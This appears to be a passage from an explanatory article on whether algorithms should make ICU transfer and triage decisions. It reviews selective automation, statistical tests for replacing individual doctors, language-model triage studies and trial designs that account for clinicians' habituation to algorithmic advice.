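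The agreement on monitoring is weaker than it looks. Consensus required more than 70% support, and level 4 received 63.6% in the first two rounds and 72.7% in the third. Those figures match 7 and 8 people out of 11, although the study reports 19 participants and no dropouts. If only 11 answered this question, the consensus depended on one person changing their mind. Bienefeld and colleagues also acknowledge that showing experts the group's answers may push outliers to conform.

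A study like this can show what developers and clinicians would accept and uncover practical problems such as the nurse's double work, but it cannot show whether more patients would survive under one arrangement than another. Neither the data scientists nor the clinicians had ever seen an algorithm run ICU transfers alone.

### Software that already acts alone

Software already performs some medical tasks without a clinician approving each action. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Some ventilators adjust their support as the patient's breathing changes, and many laboratories let software release routine results and hold unusual ones for a person to check.

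| Automatic action | Can staff correct a mistake? | When does the result become clear? | What is at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a laboratory result | Usually, by repeating the test | Often at the next test | One part of the evidence about a patient |
| Adjusting a ventilator | Usually, by changing the setting | Within minutes | One patient's breathing, with staff nearby |
| Shocking a heart | No, but an unnecessary shock rarely kills | Within seconds | Death within minutes if the device fails to act |
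| Ordering an ICU transfer | Partly, but the bed may be gone | After hours or days | A patient's survival, and a bed that someone else may need |

The defibrillator shows that high stakes do not rule out automation. It acts alone because nobody could approve the shock in time, and its sensors soon show whether the rhythm has returned to normal. But when a ward patient gets worse over several hours, a clinician usually has time to visit.

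The bigger difference between adjusting a ventilator and deciding on a transfer is feedback. If a ventilator gives too little support, the patient's oxygen level falls and staff can turn the setting up. But a patient who recovers in intensive care may not have needed to go there, so an algorithm could make thousands of unnecessary transfers that appeared successful.

### Automating some patients' decisions

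The laboratory uses a form of selective automation, in which software handles routine results and people handle the rest. Alur and colleagues worked out how it might apply to their seven risk groups of emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding.

Since the algorithm could not tell the patients in a group apart, the researchers considered only three options for each group: admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave each decision to the doctor. With three options for each of seven groups, the number of possible policies is

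3⁷ = 2,187.

The researchers tested these policies on the 724 patients they had held back, and highlighted two of the policies.

| Policy | Decisions automated | Sensitivity | Share of the other patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide for everyone | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Algorithm admits the highest-risk group, doctors decide for the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctors decide for one middle group, algorithm decides for the rest | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

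Automating decisions for the highest-risk patients changed none of them, because the doctors had admitted all of these patients anyway. Alur and colleagues suggest that such a rule could still make care safer by ensuring every high-risk patient gets immediate attention. The benefit would have to come from speed, or from preventing a rare mistake that did not occur among these patients.

About 42% of patients in the full dataset had an outcome that justified admission. At that rate, automating 86% of decisions would have avoided about 98 unnecessary admissions among the 724 patients, but it would have missed about seven more patients who needed to be admitted. Some hospitals might accept one extra miss for every 14 unnecessary admissions avoided, but this would not meet guidelines for bleeding patients, which call for an algorithm's decision rule to have a sensitivity of at least 99%. Alur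 and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use for this reason.

Even 97.4% may be too high for new patients. The researchers compared all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, so the one that looks best probably does so partly by chance. The gap between 97.4% and 99% is also only about five patients, so showing that a policy meets the standard would require a much larger test.

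The method would be harder to use for ICU transfers. The highest-risk group on a ward includes people with little to gain from intensive care and people who have refused it, so an algorithm could not safely move them all. It would be easier to let the algorithm decide that low-risk patients can stay where they are. Hospitals partly do this already when they send no alert, but a worried nurse can still call for help. Like the test for private information, the method assumes that decisions do not affect outcomes. Alur and colleagues also caution that it needs a stable mix of patients.

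### Replacing some doctors and keeping others

A hospital could instead let the algorithm replace only the doctors it clearly outperforms. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to identify these doctors. It uses data from free checkups in China for couples planning a pregnancy, in which doctors judged whether each couple was at high risk of an abnormal birth.

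Comparing an algorithm with the average doctor can be misleading, even if every doctor is as good as the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm can achieve any of these results, depending on its threshold:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% |

A strict doctor matches the top row and a cautious one matches the bottom row. Their average sensitivity is 70% and their average false-alarm rate is 25%, which looks worse than the algorithm's middle row even though neither doctor is less accurate than the algorithm. They only disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. Some comparisons between clinicians and early warning scores may have this problem, since they pool many people's judgements.

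Feng and colleagues therefore tested each doctor separately, using the following procedure:

1. Estimate the doctor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from past cases, along with the range of values that chance could explain.
2. Calculate the algorithm's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at every threshold.
3. Look for one threshold at which there is at least a 95% probability that the algorithm is no worse than the doctor on both measures.
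4. If there is one, replace the doctor's decisions with the algorithm's at that threshold.

The researchers applied this Bayesian test to 584 doctors with more than 300 patients each, and it replaced 269 of them (46.1%) with the algorithm. A more conservative test, based on conventional confidence regions, replaced 175 (30.0%). On cases they had set aside, the algorithm and the 315 doctors who remained under the Bayesian test had a combined sensitivity of 33.2%, compared with 22.6% for all the doctors. The false-alarm rate fell from 20.7% to 18.6%.

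Suppose 50 of 1,000 couples go on to have an abnormal birth. The doctors would identify 11 of the 50 and give about 196 false alarms. The mixed system would identify 17 and give about 176 false alarms. The mixed system is clearly better, but it would still miss two thirds of the abnormal births, and fewer than one in ten of its warnings would be right.

The result depended heavily on whether the doctors or the algorithm were the default. When the researchers made the algorithm the default and kept a doctor only if there was strong evidence that the doctor was better, they kept six or seven of the 584 doctors, depending on the test. For about 300 doctors, there was no strong evidence that either the doctor or the algorithm was better. A hospital could therefore get opposite answers from the same records about whether algorithms should replace clinicians.

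The test is also more likely to replace doctors who have seen many patients, because it can measure their errors more precisely. A junior doctor who makes poor decisions may keep deciding because there is too little evidence against him. Feng and colleagues point out that juniors who learn by making some bad decisions may become better seniors, so letting them decide could help future patients but harm current ones. In their data, no combination of doctors and algorithm beat the algorithm's own best results, although one did in a simulation where many doctors used private information well.

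Few hospitals could apply this test to ICU transfers. In the British study by Grieve and colleagues, clinicians assessed an average of about 266 eligible ward patients per hospital, fewer than Feng and colleagues required for a single doctor. Outcomes would also be less useful because they rarely show whether a transfer was necessary.

### Language models in triage

General-purpose language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can read free text as well as numbers, so they might use observations that a conventional score leaves out. In *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models*, Lansiaux and Chazard (2025) compared three kinds of AI on French emergency triage and found that the language model was the most accurate. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

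A much larger Greek study found only moderate agreement between language models and doctors. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* covers 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Emergency physicians had rated each patient on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. The two best of seven models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians' rating for 61.7% of patients. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more, was about 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

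These figures measure agreement with physicians, so they cannot show that the physicians were better, and a model that correctly disagreed with a mistaken physician would score lower. By these figures, a hospital that let one of these models triage alone would change the urgency level of more than a third of its patients without knowing whether the changes were improvements. The developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

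Written test cases can make models look more capable than they are. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models had an overall accuracy of 89.11% on 50 invented cases. Half of the cases required immediate emergency care, so a rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models were good at recognising these emergencies but often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Most such studies use simulated cases, according to Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), who used real conversations from Korean emergency departments in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*.

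In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models a conversation between a nurse and a patient bit by bit and checked their predictions at five points. The models picked out relevant facts from the later parts of the conversation, but they gave the correct urgency level a lower probability as the conversation went on. This weakness would matter a great deal for ICU transfers. The models also tended to choose middle levels, and they agreed with each other more than with the correct answers.

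Patients on a ward also deteriorate gradually. If a woman has a mild fever in the morning and becomes confused by evening, the confusion should change the decision. A model that keeps treating her as a mild case would be dangerous if it had final authority, and a second model checking it might not help if both make the same mistake. However, language models wrote 425 of the 475 conversations, so the test may not reflect how patients and nurses really talk.

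The Greek and Australian studies tested models alone, so they do not show whether a model and a physician would do better together. The closest evidence is the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone did better than physicians who used it, though the trial used only written cases.

### How to test it

A hospital could begin by running the algorithm silently for several months, recording each transfer it would have ordered without showing clinicians. Researchers could then check how often the algorithm disagreed with clinicians, whether a change in the records had disrupted it, and what happened to patients it would have moved but clinicians kept on the ward. They would not learn how the patients who did move would have fared had they stayed.

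The next step would be to show clinicians the recommendations for a random selection of patients and hide them for the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a trial can compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone, even though people make every final decision. The method judges each decision by what would have happened under a baseline choice. For transfers, the baseline could be staying on the ward, and a transfer would then count as correct if the patient would have deteriorated there.

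Suppose each group has 500 patients, with these results:

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients transferred | 100 | 110 |
| Patients kept on the ward who deteriorated | 15 | 10 |

Because patients were randomised, both groups contain the same number who would deteriorate if left on the ward, apart from chance differences. With advice, clinicians missed five fewer of these patients, so they must have correctly transferred five more. They made ten more transfers, so the other five were unnecessary. The researchers can work this out without knowing which transfers were unnecessary.

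The trial provides less evidence about how the algorithm would do alone. If clinicians kept a patient on the ward whom the algorithm would have moved, researchers can see whether she deteriorated. But if clinicians moved 40 patients whom the algorithm would have kept on the ward, then without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all 40 might have deteriorated had they stayed. The trial can therefore give a range for how well the algorithm would do, but that range may be too wide to settle who should decide. The approach by Ben-Michael and colleagues also works for algorithms that were not part of the trial, so a hospital could assess several scores with the same data.

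A direct answer would require a trial with three arms: clinicians alone, clinicians advised by the algorithm, and the algorithm subject to a limited clinician veto. In the third arm, the algorithm's decision would stand unless a clinician cancelled it for a reason on a short list, such as a patient's refusal or an obvious error in the data. The list would protect patients from the most predictable failures while preventing clinicians from overruling the algorithm merely because they disagreed. Clinicians should also be allowed to move a patient who is visibly collapsing, whatever the score. Ethics committees would probably insist on good results from the earlier stages before approving such a trial.

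The researchers should measure survival and serious complications among all ward patients, including those who waited because someone else had the bed. They should also randomise whole hospitals, because otherwise an extra transfer in one arm could take a bed from a patient in another. Wang and Baiocchi recommend considering this design where decision-makers compete for limited resources, and give ICU beds as an example.

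Such a trial would need about 27,000 high-risk patients, 9,000 in each of three arms, to detect a fall in their death rate from 18.6% to 17.0% with the usual statistical settings. Randomising whole hospitals would increase that number, perhaps several times over. The RWJBarnabas before-and-after study included only 23,132 high-risk patients across 11 hospitals.

Clinicians also change as they use an algorithm. If a trial shows the same doctor advice for half of her patients, her decisions about the other half are no longer those of a doctor who has never used it. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with repeated use. They separate the overall effect into two parts:

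overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is how advice changes a doctor's decisions the first time they receive it, and the habituation effect is how that changes with use. Advice might at first raise the share of correct decisions by 3 percentage points, but the share might then fall by 4 points as doctors start to ignore the advice. The overall effect would be a loss of 1 point, which a short trial would miss.

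Randomising each patient separately can also bias the result. In one simple model, doctors agree with the algorithm more often the more they use it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial, the error in the estimated benefit approaches

−(1 − p) × (2m − 1) × b,

where p is the share of decisions with advice, m is the algorithm's accuracy, and b is the eventual rise in agreement from constant use. If half of the decisions come with advice, the algorithm is right 90% of the time and agreement would rise by 10 percentage points, the error is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.04. The trial would understate the benefit by 4 percentage points. If doctors instead grew tired of false alarms and ignored more of the advice, it would overstate the benefit.

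Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some doctors always receive the algorithm's advice, some never do, and others start or stop receiving it at different times. Researchers can measure loss of skill by comparing the unaided decisions of doctors who stopped with those of doctors who never had advice. If the doctors who stopped made worse decisions, that would suggest that using the algorithm had weakened their judgement.

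The design needs many doctors. In simulations where doctors relied on the algorithm more over time, eventually agreeing with it 10 percentage points more often, the design estimated the overall benefit more accurately than randomising each decision only when the trial had more than about 830 doctors. Hospitals would have to pool their staff to reach that number. A trial of the algorithm with a limited veto could use the same idea by returning transfer decisions to clinicians at some hospitals before the trial ended. This would test whether those doctors could still make the decisions as well as doctors who had never stopped making them.
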